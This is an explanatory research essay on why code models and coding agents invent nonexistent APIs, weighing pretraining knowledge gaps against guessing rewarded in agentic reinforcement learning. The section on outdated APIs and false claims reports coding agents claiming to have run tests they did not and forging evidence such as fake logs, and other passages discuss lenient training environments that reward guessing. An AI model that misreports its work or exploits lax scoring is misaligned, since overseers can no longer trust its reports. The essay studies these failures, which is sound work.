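# Do invented APIs come from pretraining or from agentic reinforcement learning?

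## What invented APIs are and where in training they could arise

An application programming interface (API) is the set of names through which one program uses another, including packages, their functions, the web addresses (endpoints) where a service takes requests, and the parameters that each function or endpoint accepts. Language models that write code sometimes call names that do not exist. These names are invented APIs, and researchers usually call the error "API hallucination." It matters most in coding agents, which run the code they write. There are two rival accounts of how training produces it.

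Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) give a typical case in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*. They gave CodeGemma-7B, a code model from Google, an unfinished Python script for Amazon Web Services (AWS). A comment in the script called for a line to complete a "lifecycle action", a pause during which a new server waits for its setup. The model chose the right function, `complete_lifecycle_action`, and passed it three correct parameters, but the fourth, `LifecycleHookToken`, is not on AWS's reference page for the function, *CompleteLifecycleAction*. The page lists a `LifecycleActionToken` and a `LifecycleHookName`, which the model seems to have combined.

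CodeGemma-7B only completes code, and nobody ran this line. An agent would have run it, and Boto3, the AWS library for Python, would have raised an error naming the unknown parameter and listing the permitted ones.

### Kinds of invented API and how to check them

The largest thing a model can invent is a whole package. Python programmers install packages from a public registry called PyPI and JavaScript programmers from one called npm, so a package can be checked by looking up its name in the registry. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) found that 3.6 to 5.0 percent of the package mentions from five recent models were inventions. The study counted a name as absent only if two separate queries both failed to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. It also compared each package's creation date with when the model wrote the name, since somebody may register an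 invented name afterwards.

Correct import names can also be mistaken for invented packages. The package scikit-image is imported as `skimage`, so `import skimage` is correct, but `pip install skimage` fetches whatever someone has put on PyPI under that name. Earlier versions of Churilov's study listed 127 names as invented by all five models, but 26 of them were correct import names of this kind. A successful lookup doesn't prove that the model suggested the right package. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a classifier flagged 179 package suggestions from coding models as inventions, and about half of the names existed on PyPI, as lookalikes or as squats (packages that someone registers under a name close to a better-known one).

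At the next level down, models invent functions and parameters. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) links these inventions to the errors that Python raises. For example, a missing function produces an attribute or import error. But running cloud code requires an account and may change real servers, so Jain and colleagues used stubs, which are empty functions with the same signatures as the real ones. Python tries to bind the model's call to the stub and fails if the call includes a parameter that the signature lacks or omits one that it requires.

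Failed bindings therefore include more than invented APIs. Jain and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's failures on cloud functions that are rare in public code. In 53 percent of the failures, the model called a function that does not exist, in 34 percent it called the right function with the wrong arguments, and in 13 percent it called a real function that does something else. Only the nonexistent functions and the made-up parameters among the wrong arguments count as invented APIs. Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025) made a similar distinction in *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, where they classified 6,701 misuses by hand and separated fabricated methods and parameters from valid calls that did the wrong job and from missing or redundant calls.

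For cloud configuration files, a schema serves the same purpose as the stub, giving a machine-readable list of what each resource accepts. According to *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025), AWS templates fail with the message "Additional properties are not allowed" when a model makes up an attribute or borrows one from another AWS service. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) found that schema errors made up 94.5 percent of technical validation failures, with invalid arguments, blocks and resources as the main pattern. The accuracy of all these checks depends on the list they use. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) compared command-line options with each program's help text and manual, and all 198 of its false alarms were real options that the extraction had missed.

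Invented APIs are harder to detect in web services, because many services do not reject bad requests. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent plausible but wrong filter names to 15 public research APIs. Ten ignored at least one such filter, reported success and returned the count for the unfiltered query, which in the worst case was 691 times too large. The other five returned an error. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *SilentProbe* that API designers call these two policies lenient and strict handling. An agent may therefore have invented a parameter even if its log shows no errors. Comparing each request with the service's published parameters before sending it is a safer check.

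The remaining kind is the invented tool. An agent's tools are the actions made available by its harness, the software around the model that defines the tools, runs the calls and returns the results. The harness has the complete list of tools, so it can easily check whether a tool's name is on the list and whether the tool declares the arguments used. Iyer (2026) built such a check in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, and gives the example of a model that has seen `delete_file` many times and emits `wipe_disk`. The check can't detect a call to the wrong tool with arguments that happen to fit, but that error is a bad choice of tool rather than an invention.

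The number of calls to nonexistent tools depends heavily on how the harness collects calls. Iyer ran ten models both through an interface that restricts output to the declared tools and by asking for free-form JSON text. The free-form setting produced 34 calls to nonexistent tools and the constrained one 3, all from two of the smallest models. Iyer wrote the prompts to provoke errors, so these counts don't measure everyday rates. The gap between the settings shows that a comparison between two models means little unless both ran in the same harness.

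### Recalled interfaces and listed tools

The models that invented `LifecycleHookToken` and `wipe_disk` made similar-looking mistakes with different information in their prompts. CodeGemma-7B had no documentation in its prompt and had to produce the parameter `LifecycleHookToken` from its weights. An API that a model has to produce this way is a recalled interface. A model that calls `wipe_disk` has the names of the available tools in its prompt, and tools named there are called listed tools.

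A model may get a recalled interface wrong because it never learned the right form. That cannot fully explain errors with a listed tool, because the right form appears a few hundred words earlier. The model must also lose track of the list, or a habit from earlier training must override it. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) describes "ghost tool" calls, which often name a related tool from a sibling library. Li and colleagues saw models alter the parameter names of tools whose schema they had been given, for example by dropping a bracketed suffix. Much of the evidence on invented APIs concerns only recalled interfaces or only listed tools, and applying a result about one to the other requires further argument.

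Real agent runs contain both. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a model repair software, and confirmed that 9,595 of 120,801 calls were based on false assumptions about the environment. Unavailable imports and packages made up 24 percent of these, missing functions and other symbols 17 percent, and violations of the tool schema 13 percent. Most of the rest were wrong file paths. The three API-like groups together make up about 4 percent of all calls. This is an upper bound on invented APIs, because the import group includes real packages that nobody had installed, and some of the missing symbols belonged to the repository's own code, which the agent could have read. Just 101 runs produced 1,220 of the schema violations.

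### Outdated APIs and false claims

An outdated API differs from an invented one in that it exists or once did. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) describes a model that was asked to replace `setAudioStreamType`, a deprecated Android method, with its modern counterpart. In its replacement, the model used `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, a constant that Android does not define. Writing the deprecated method would be a different kind of failure, because the model would be repeating something it had learned that was once correct.

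The same error message can appear when a model invents a parameter and when the installed library is too old to recognise a real one. In a question on AWS's forum, *boto3 1.9.212 not able to create channel ChannelClass not setting up*, a user reports the error "Unknown parameter in input" for `ChannelClass`, a real parameter that the installed version of Boto3 was too old to recognise. AWS's support page *How do I resolve "unknown service", "parameter validation failed"* traces a range of such errors to old versions of the library. A study that measures invented APIs by counting error messages will also count some of these errors unless it keeps the library version fixed.

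False claims about tool use, such as an agent reporting that it ran tests when it did not, are also distinct from invented APIs. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents on business software, labels them separately from invented endpoints. Checking for them requires comparing the agent's statement with the log of its actions rather than consulting a registry. Among 547 safety incidents reported by users of coding tools, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, found 86 with an unsupported claim of having done something and 53 with forged evidence such as a fake log, against 10 with an invented function and 1 with an invented package. Invented functions are probably reported less often partly because they tend to fail at once and the agent fixes them.

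### What each stage of training teaches about APIs

*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of training: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers of coding agents commonly add mid-training after pretraining and agentic reinforcement learning at the end.

Pretraining produces a base model by adjusting the model's weights to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast collection of web pages and source code. Most of a model's information about public libraries comes from this stage. When a file contains `LifecycleActionToken`, training raises the probability of that name and lowers the probability of the alternatives. A function that appears in only three files gets very few of these corrections. The feedback comes only from the text, and the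 code is never run. Public code also contains typos, private helper functions and calls to long-outdated versions, and the model learns to predict those too.

Mid-training continues the same prediction task on a smaller, more selective mixture, often with a lot of code, long documents and synthetic text. Developers can use it to add recent documentation, which can fill gaps in the model's knowledge. Some also include records of agents using tools, which can teach the model habits. The model still doesn't make calls of its own to a real service and get responses.

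In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples of requests and good answers, including tool calls. Gao and colleagues point out that this stage has no explicit signal for tokens that the model must not produce. If an example confidently calls a function that barely appeared in the pretraining data, imitating it may teach the model the function, but it may also teach the model to write confident calls whether or not it has learned the function.

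Preference training, whose best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, does supply negative feedback. People or another model compare answers, and training moves the model towards the preferred ones. But a judge who reads code without running it will not easily notice that `LifecycleHookToken` is invented, and may well prefer a fluent answer to one that admits ignorance.

Agentic reinforcement learning lets the model act through tools over several steps and rewards it for the outcome, for instance when a program passes its tests. The model can now get an error message when it invents a call. In *ToolRLA* (2026), an unknown tool name returns an error with the valid names, and about 5 percent of the earlier fine-tuning examples show a model making this mistake and recovering. Invented tool calls fell from about 8 percent after fine-tuning to under 1 percent after reinforcement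 learning. The prompt also listed every valid tool at each step, so the drop can't be attributed to the reward alone. Other environments accept calls that the real service would reject, or fail to penalise them, so they don't correct the model's mistake.

### The two explanations

According to the pretraining explanation, models invent APIs when their weights do not hold the correct form of the API they need. The model then produces a likely-looking continuation, as it was trained to do in pretraining. Fuentes, in *AWS Agent Toolkit*, an AWS post promoting a product, says that the agent is guessing from training data frozen in the past and that live documentation is the cure. The post's example is a parameter that AWS had renamed, so strictly it is an outdated API, not an invented one. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) takes a related view when it contrasts invention with reward hacking,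 in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. An agent that calls a nonexistent compression API has gained nothing by it, since "nothing rewarded the fabrication".

Supporters of the reinforcement learning explanation would dispute that last point. A model with a knowledge gap does not have to make a call. It could open the documentation, ask the user or decline, and its guessing propensity is the chance that it makes a call instead. If the practice environment accepts guesses, or gives the same reward for a finished task however many bad calls came before, then training did reward guessing, if only because it saved effort. Dip and colleagues cite earlier work for the general claim that models guess because training and scoring reward a guess. Their own experiment shows how much the readiness to answer can change while the information stays the same. When agents built on seven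 open models were warned that a count had failed a check, 70.1 percent of their answers were still wrong. A short addition to the prompt, allowing the answer "cannot be determined", reduced this to 18.2 percent. The experiment tested reporting a number, not naming a function, and it does not show which stage of training produced the habit.

The two explanations are compatible. When a model recalls an interface from memory, an invention usually requires both a gap in its knowledge and a guess to fill it. Agentic reinforcement learning is not necessary, because CodeGemma-7B, a plain completion model, invented its parameter without it. The remaining dispute is over how much this last stage increases or reduces invention in the agents people now use. Pretraining is a weaker explanation when the tools are listed in the prompt, because a gap in the weights matters less when the model can read the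 answer there.

The answer determines where a developer should spend effort. If most invented APIs come from gaps in the model's knowledge, the remedy is better data and documentation. Jain and colleagues found that putting the correct specification of the function into the prompt raised the small model StarCoder2-3B's valid calls from 41.8 to 86.8 percent. Incorrect documentation can do harm, though. GPT-4o's valid calls to common functions dropped from 93.7 to 54.6 percent when it was given a search tool that found the right page only half the time. If most invented APIs come from guessing, documentation that the agent never opens will do little. The training environments would instead have to return the errors that a strict service returns and reward the agent for looking things up.

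## What it means to say that one stage of training caused the error

A model is trained in stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. To say that one stage caused an error is to compare the finished model with a hypothetical one for which that stage went differently and the others stayed the same. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines a stage's effect as the difference in behaviour between the finished model and a model that skipped that stage's updates but went through all the others. For invented APIs, the behaviour is the rate of invented calls.

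Whether a stage of training caused an agent to invent API calls depends on what the stage is compared with. For pretraining, a useful question is how far the rate of invented calls would fall if the corpus held, say, a hundred more files that use `complete_lifecycle_action`, since without any pretraining there would be no model to make calls. Agentic reinforcement learning allows at least two comparisons, which can give opposite answers. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an agent invents 5 percent of its calls without this stage, 3 percent after training in a lenient environment (one that accepts calls the real service would reject) and 1 percent after training in a strict one. Training in the lenient environment then lowered the rate by 2 points compared with skipping the stage, but raised it by 2 points compared with training in the strict environment.

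Keeping the other stages the same means keeping their training recipe the same. In agentic reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own practice attempts, so a gap left by pretraining also changes those attempts. If the whole process were rerun, these indirect effects would count as part of pretraining's effect.

Rerunning a stage of training takes a lot of compute, especially for the first stage. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) needed two otherwise identical pretraining runs to measure the effect of a single 194-token passage that appeared in one row of one batch, at step 200 of 9,536. Zhang and colleagues avoid retraining by approximating how a stage's effect carries through the later updates. Their estimates correlated with the results of real retraining at 0.86 to 0.98 for a classifier of toxic comments, and at 0.55 to 0.84 for a classifier of face images. But the bound on the approximation's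 error grows exponentially with the number of steps still to come, so the bound is weakest for pretraining, and it is not yet known whether the method works on large models.

### Four roles a stage can play

A stage creates an error if the error would not exist without it. Pretraining creates an error when the corpus doesn't contain a parameter and the model makes up a plausible name for it. Fine-tuning on examples that call a company's internal tool could also create one, if the model later calls that tool where it isn't available. A stage amplifies an error if it makes the model more likely to repeat an error it already made, for instance by rewarding guesses from a model that already guessed occasionally.

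A stage can also expose an error that was already there. A base model continues text and rarely acts as an agent, so it makes few tool calls and has few chances to invent one. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) examined a similar error, citations of articles and court cases that do not exist, in three model families. It compared copies of each model saved after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and the final stage. On questions about real but obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8 percent in the base models to 56.7 percent in the final ones. But the base models rarely cited anything. In OLMo 2, one of the families, only 5.3 percent of the base model's answers contained a citation, against 76 percent of the final version's. Part of the increase must therefore come from citing more often. For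 APIs, counting inventions per call instead of per task reduces this problem, as does showing the base model some examples of tool use so that it makes calls at all.

The last role a stage can play is failing to correct an error. Preference training may leave every invented parameter in place if nobody runs the code. Skipping the stage would then leave the same errors, so its effect is zero by Zhang and colleagues' definition. It counts as a cause only when compared with a version of the stage in which somebody runs the code.

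### Splitting the rate into parts

A simple formula separates the quantities that different stages change:

rate = g × e × (1 − c) + a

Here g is the share of occasions on which the model has a knowledge gap, e is the probability that it guesses when it has a gap, and c is the probability that the agent or its harness catches the mistake before sending the call. The last term, a, is the rate at which the model invents calls out of a habit from training, regardless of what it knows. For example, an agent adds to a when it keeps calling a search tool that existed in its training environment but doesn't exist in its current harness.

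Pretraining and mid-training mostly determine g, while later stages mostly change e, c and a. The formula is simplified: it counts every guess as wrong, although some guesses at regularly named functions will be right, and it assumes that no call comes from both habit and ignorance.

In this made-up example, the model has a gap 20 percent of the time for rare APIs and 2 percent of the time for popular ones. If e = 0.5 and c = 0.4, the rate for rare APIs is 0.20 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.4), or 6 percent.

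| Illustrative case | Rare APIs (g = 0.20) | Popular APIs (g = 0.02) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning: e = 0.5, c = 0.4, a = 0 | 6.0% | 0.60% | 10 to 1 |
| Reinforcement learning raises e to 0.8 | 9.6% | 0.96% | 10 to 1 |
| It also adds a habit, a = 0.02 | 11.6% | 2.96% | about 3.9 to 1 |

In the second case, reinforcement learning has raised both rates by 60 percent and left the ratio between them at 10 to 1. A researcher who compared only rare and popular APIs would see a steep popularity gradient, as the pretraining explanation predicts, and could easily miss that later training had made the errors much more frequent. The gradient shows that gaps in the model's knowledge affect the error rate, but it does not rule out an effect of reinforcement learning.

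In the third case the gradient flattens, because the habit adds the same 2 points to both columns. A flattened gradient suggests a learned habit but doesn't prove one. Mid-training on documentation also flattens it, by filling gaps for rare APIs. A faulty check that flags real calls as invented at a constant rate has the same effect, since those false alarms look like a. And if the model already guesses at nearly every rare API, training can only raise e for the popular ones, which also flattens the gradient.

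### Why shares of blame are not unique

When causes multiply, no single percentage of invented APIs can be attributed to pretraining or to reinforcement learning, because the shares depend on the order in which the causes are added. In the table, the rate is 0.6 percent for a popular API before reinforcement learning and 9.6 percent for a rare API after it (without the habit), a difference of 9 points. Widening the gap first raises the rate from 0.6 to 6.0 percent, and the extra guessing then raises it to 9.6, so the gap accounts for 60 percent of the difference and guessing for 40. In the other order, the extra guessing raises the rate from 0.6 to only 0.96 percent, so the gap accounts for 96 percent of the difference and guessing for 4.

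Averaging the two orders, a convention called the Shapley value, attributes 78 percent of the increase to the gap and 22 percent to the extra guessing. Comparing the factors on a logarithmic scale gives 83 and 17 percent. All of these splits are valid, and more data would not decide between them. But each intervention would lower the rate by a definite amount. For rare APIs, where the rate is 9.6 percent, reducing the gap to the level of popular APIs would lower it to 0.96 percent, and undoing the extra guessing would lower it to 6 percent. An agent with no gaps, or one that never guessed, would have a rate of zero, so in that sense each cause is responsible for all of the errors.

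### What a crossed experiment would estimate

Researchers could measure these rates directly by varying both causes at once. They would train one copy of a base model in a strict environment and another in a lenient one, then test both on familiar and unfamiliar APIs in the same harness. For each kind of API, the difference between the copies' rates estimates the effect of leniency. If the lenient copy's rates are higher by the same factor for both kinds, it probably guesses more. If they are higher by the same number of percentage points, a habit is more likely.

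If the experimenters also measured g separately, perhaps by making the model write each call with no chance to look it up, they could work out the terms of the formula. In the last row of the table, the two rates differ by 8.64 points and the two values of g by 0.18. Dividing the first difference by the second gives 0.48 for e × (1 − c), and the rest of either rate gives a = 0.02. To separate e from c, they would also need logs of which mistakes the agent caught before sending the call.

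Comparing strict with lenient reinforcement learning measures only the effect of leniency. Measuring the effect of reinforcement learning as a whole requires a third copy of the model trained without it. Popularity is a poor measure of how much a model saw of a library in training, because popular libraries may also have clearer names or better documentation. A better experiment would use made-up libraries, adding a random half of them to the pretraining data and withholding the rest.

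Naboulsi's study of citations has a similar crossed structure, with training stage on one side and familiarity on the other. A third of its 900 questions concerned well-known works, a third obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation at all. Naboulsi predicted that if training rewards fabrication, the rise across stages would be steepest for obscure works. It wasn't. Each stage multiplied the odds of a fabricated citation by about 2.4, and the additional factor for obscure works was 1.09, with a confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.21. The formula makes this null result less damaging to the reward explanation than it looks, since a stage that raises only e multiplies the rates for known and obscure items alike. (Odds and rates diverge when rates are as high as these, so the match is loose.)

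Most of the rise had already happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, which counts against reinforcement learning as its main source. Naboulsi also notes that instruction-following could explain the results, since fabrication in the later checkpoints rose from 34 to 74 percent when the prompt asked for citations. Naboulsi says a proof would require changing the reward during training, but the study only compares released models.

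### Why pretraining leaves errors behind

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) presents a widely discussed theory that covers both knowledge gaps and guessing, though for false statements in general and not for APIs. It argues that pretraining produces errors even from an error-free corpus, and that those errors persist because of how models are usually graded.

Their first argument connects writing with judging. Divide all plausible statements into valid ones and errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Make a test set with half its statements from the training text and half chosen at random from the errors. The model can serve as a classifier on this test if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

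err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the chance that the model generates an error, err_iiv is its error rate on the "is it valid?" test and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their true share of the training text. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. A well-calibrated model that cannot tell true statements from plausible errors must therefore produce some of the errors.

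Their main example of a case where a model can't tell true statements from false ones is an arbitrary fact such as a birthday, which no pattern predicts. The error rate on such facts is at least roughly the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent wrong. This extends a result proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), and it rests on Alan Turing's idea that when many items in a sample have appeared only once, many others have probably not appeared at all.

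The full bound subtracts δ and two further terms from the singleton rate. One is 2 divided by the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, and the other is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, the 20 percent becomes about 18. The bound fits API parameters less well. If a parameter has only four plausible wrong names, the first of these two terms is 0.5 and the bound is uninformative. API names also aren't arbitrary. A model that knows AWS's naming style can sometimes get an unseen name right, and the same regularities make `LifecycleHookToken` look right. The theorem gives good reason to expect more errors on rarely seen APIs, but it doesn't predict their rate.

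It also assumes that the training text has no errors, the questions resemble those in training, each fact has one wording, and the answers to different questions are independent. Kalai and colleagues expect messier text to cause more errors. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's framework a fact is whatever the source of the documents can contain, with no separate notion of truth. By that standard, a function that a library removed years ago still counts as a fact if old code uses it, and a parameter released yesterday does not.

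The theory also allows for causes of error other than low frequency. A later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), notes that books and articles usually appear many times in training text, yet models have often invented references to them. It suggests that neural networks may represent lists of such works badly. If so, g can be above zero even for an API that appears often.

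Finally, the theorem shows that errors are unavoidable only for calibrated base models. A system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is poorly calibrated. The theorem does not cover how much a model guesses after later training.

### Why grading rewards guesses

The second argument is that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. A correct answer scores 1, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0. A model whose best answer has probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average by giving it and none by abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when p is above t. With a 3-point penalty, for example, p must be above 75 percent. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks used right-or-wrong grading, including SWE-bench, which gives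 a coding agent credit when its patch passes the tests.

The *Nature* version compares OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on a set of factual questions. GPT-5-mini often abstained, so it made far fewer errors than o4-mini, which answered almost everything and got over three quarters wrong. But o4-mini was slightly more accurate, so a ranking by accuracy favors the model that guessed more.

This argument assumes that models end up behaving as if they maximised their score, because developers either train on such grading or use it to choose which models to release. *Paper close reading: Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, asks why, in that case, the leading closed models hallucinate less even as their benchmark scores climb. Presumably their developers also reward other things. The post also raises a problem that matters more for invented APIs. The grader in Kalai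 and colleagues' argument never accepts a wrong answer, whereas real graders can accept a plausible one. A lenient environment can likewise give an invented call full marks, which is a stronger incentive to guess than the one in the original argument.

Unlike the exam-taker in the argument, coding agents can also open the documentation. Right-or-wrong grading gives full marks to a correct call even if the agent looked it up first, so it favours guessing only if looking things up takes a lot of effort or often fails, or if a wrong guess carries no penalty because the agent can try again. Kalai and colleagues note that a model with a search tool still gains by guessing when the search finds nothing.

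### Replies and tests

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, attribute false answers to the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, rather than to incentives. In their view, a transformer cannot abstain because it must always produce a next token and has no internal sign of its own ignorance. They report that an external checker, which blocks any claim it cannot confirm against a structured source, eliminated false answers. But "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and a model can learn when to produce it. The checker's success shows that raising c works, but not whether training can lower e.

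In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested that by training the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, under two reward rules. One rule gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, and the other gave 0 for abstaining. Averaged over four sets of factual questions, without a search tool, the model answered 53 percent wrongly and abstained on about 15 percent before this training. The first rule raised wrong answers to 63 percent and eliminated abstention, while the second cut wrong answers to 21 percent and raised abstention to nearly half the questions. Correct answers stayed between 31 and 37 percent throughout. The reward changed e a lot and g very little, which strongly supports Kalai and colleagues' second argument, at least for factual questions answered without tools.

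Penalising errors can go too far, however. *TruthRL*'s second rule kept a useful balance, but *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of this kind can push a model to abstain on everything, after which it stops learning. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. A perfectly rational agent would answer whenever its confidence exceeded the threshold, but a model in training adjusts in small steps, and if answering everything loses points on average, the early steps push it towards refusing everything. As its chance of answering approaches zero, so do the learning signal that could reverse the change and the penalty that normally keeps a model close to its starting point. In the paper's experiments, a small model stopped answering questions it could still solve within ten training steps.

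To fix this, Che and colleagues propose having the model always answer and state its confidence, rewarding accurate confidence, and applying the threshold only after training. A strict environment for coding agents could cause the same problem. If the agent loses points for every rejected call and most early calls fail, it may learn to avoid an unfamiliar API altogether instead of reading the documentation.

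## What popularity, recency and knowledge cutoffs show

The most common argument for the pretraining explanation is that models invent APIs because they saw too little of the real ones in pretraining. Models invent APIs more often when the real one is rare, and how often an API appears in public code roughly measures how often a model saw it in pretraining. A similar argument uses recency instead of rarity. If a library added a function after a model's knowledge cutoff (the date after which its pretraining data contains little or nothing), the model can't have learned that function from pretraining.

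The observation about rare APIs is well supported, but the rate of invention can depend strongly on an API's popularity even when later training also has a large effect, as the made-up rates in the table above showed.

### The popularity gradient

The best measurement comes from CloudAPIBench, a benchmark by Jain and colleagues with 622 Python tasks for AWS and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Each task is an unfinished script like the one in which CodeGemma-7B invented `LifecycleHookToken`. The model's call is valid if it binds to a stub of the right function.

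Jain and colleagues estimated how often models had seen each API by counting its name in The Stack v2, one of the largest open collections of source code for pretraining. They counted both calls and definitions, but only in files connected with AWS or Azure, because generic names such as `delete_message` also appear in unrelated programs. They then sorted the APIs into three classes. The table gives the percentage of valid calls for five of the twelve models.

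| Model | High frequency (over 100 occurrences) | Medium (11 to 100) | Low (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 84.39 | 37.33 | 11.61 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.78 | 57.33 | 24.72 |
| DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | 79.02 | 22.67 | 5.24 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.24 | 70.00 | 34.83 |
| GPT-4o | 93.66 | 78.67 | 38.58 |

These models are from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would presumably score higher. The most informative row is StarCoder2-15B, a base model trained on The Stack v2, so the counts describe its own training data. Its share of valid calls still falls from 88.78 to 24.72 percent as APIs become less popular. Neither invented APIs nor their link to popularity therefore requires reinforcement learning.

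The gradient also holds for invented functions alone. On low-frequency APIs, 56 percent of StarCoder2-15B's failures were calls to functions that do not exist. Such calls made up 42 percent of all its attempts, and 33 percent of GPT-4o's. On high-frequency APIs, failures of every kind made up 11 percent of attempts for StarCoder2-15B and 6 percent for GPT-4o. The rate of invented functions is therefore at least 3.7 times as high on low-frequency APIs as on high-frequency ones for StarCoder2-15B, and at least five times as high for GPT-4o.

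The effect of model size fits the same explanation. The 33-billion-parameter version of DeepSeekCoder made valid calls more often than the 1.3-billion version, by 11 points on common APIs and 30 points on rare ones, as one would expect if larger models retain more of what they saw only a few times. But *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that larger open models were not substantially better at naming real packages for the programming language Rust. About 20 percent of the packages that models named did not exist.

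### Supplying the missing knowledge

A correlation with frequency doesn't show that missing knowledge causes the errors. The experiment described earlier is a more direct test. Jain and colleagues more than doubled StarCoder2-3B's share of valid calls, to 86.82 percent, by putting the function's specification into the prompt. Most of the gain came from the list of parameters. With the function's name alone, 52.73 percent of calls were valid, and adding a prose description raised that only to 53.22 percent. The full documentation was 13 times as long as the specification and added only 2 points. The model's weights were the same in every condition, so most of its failures came from lacking this information.

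This experiment also helps answer the objection that rare functions may be harder to call. Jain and colleagues chose functions so that the number of required arguments varied evenly within each frequency class, but other kinds of difficulty could remain. The class percentages imply that 267 of the 622 tasks were in the low-frequency class. With the specification in the prompt, StarCoder2-3B failed on 82 tasks. Even if all 82 involved rare functions, it called at least 69 percent of the rare functions correctly, compared with 11.61 percent without the specification. So rare functions are not especially hard to call when a model can read how they work.

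The names of rare functions may still be harder to guess without having seen them. In one task, a comment asks the model to add a user to a group, which almost spells out the popular AWS function `add_user_to_group`. In another, the comment asks for the latest upgrade details of a deployment, and the correct call is the rare Azure function `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. CodeGemma-7B instead called `get_latest_upgrade_details`, which does not exist. If rare functions tend to have less predictable names, the gradient overstates the effect of exposure.

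In *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested four small open models on 200 code snippets from an internal project at the Chinese technology company Huawei. Half the snippets called third-party libraries, and half called functions defined in the project itself, which the models had presumably never seen. On average, the models got 12.75 percent of the third-party calls wrong and 85.25 percent of the project-specific ones.

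The size of this difference is weaker evidence about training than it seems. Nobody could reliably name a private function from a snippet that doesn't show its definition, so the 85.25 percent figure mostly reflects information missing from the prompt. Chen and colleagues also count misuse of real functions as hallucination.

The models still got about 44 percent of the project-specific calls wrong when the prompt listed valid functions. As with listed tools, missing knowledge can't fully explain these errors. Agentic reinforcement learning can't explain them either, because the models, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, had none. Small models may just be poor at using the information in their prompts.

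### Recent packages and the knowledge cutoff

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, tested the effect of recency with two sets of prompts. One set used Stack Overflow questions and packages that were popular in 2023, and the other used those popular in earlier years. All 16 models they tested in Python invented more packages for the recent prompts, by about 10 percent on average.

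This is only a rough test of the cutoff, because some of the models' training data extended into 2023. Topics that became popular that year may also differ from older ones in other ways, such as relying on more specialised packages.

Current models show a similar difference. Churilov used the same division into all-time and last-year prompts with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. On Stack Overflow questions, 2.28 percent of package mentions were invented for the all-time prompts and 3.10 percent for the last-year ones. On prompts that a language model had written from package descriptions, the figures were 4.79 and 5.44 percent. If "last year" still means 2023, as in the original prompts, these packages appeared well before the newer models' cutoffs, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps how much text about each topic had accumulated.

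A model's knowledge seems to thin out well before its cutoff. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten recent models 1,000 programming tasks from Stack Overflow and asked them to write a version number beside each library they imported. Version numbers are indirect evidence about APIs, since they indicate which period of a library's history the model is drawing on. Depending on the model, the median version was 9 to 31 months older than the cutoff. Qwen3.5-397B had the latest cutoff, January 2026, and the longest lag, with a median version from June 2023.

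Wang and colleagues suggest that older releases have had more time to accumulate in documentation and public code, so recency matters partly because it affects how often a release appears in the training data. A function released two months before the cutoff may appear in so little text that the model hardly learns it. If so, a study that treats everything before the cutoff as known will underestimate the gaps in the model's knowledge.

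Models can also lack exact information about popular software, such as its version numbers. About 11 percent of the library mentions included a version that matched no published release, though most of these followed the library's numbering style. For example, several models gave version 4.8.0 for `opencv-python`, a widely used image-processing package whose real releases have a fourth number, such as 4.8.0.74.

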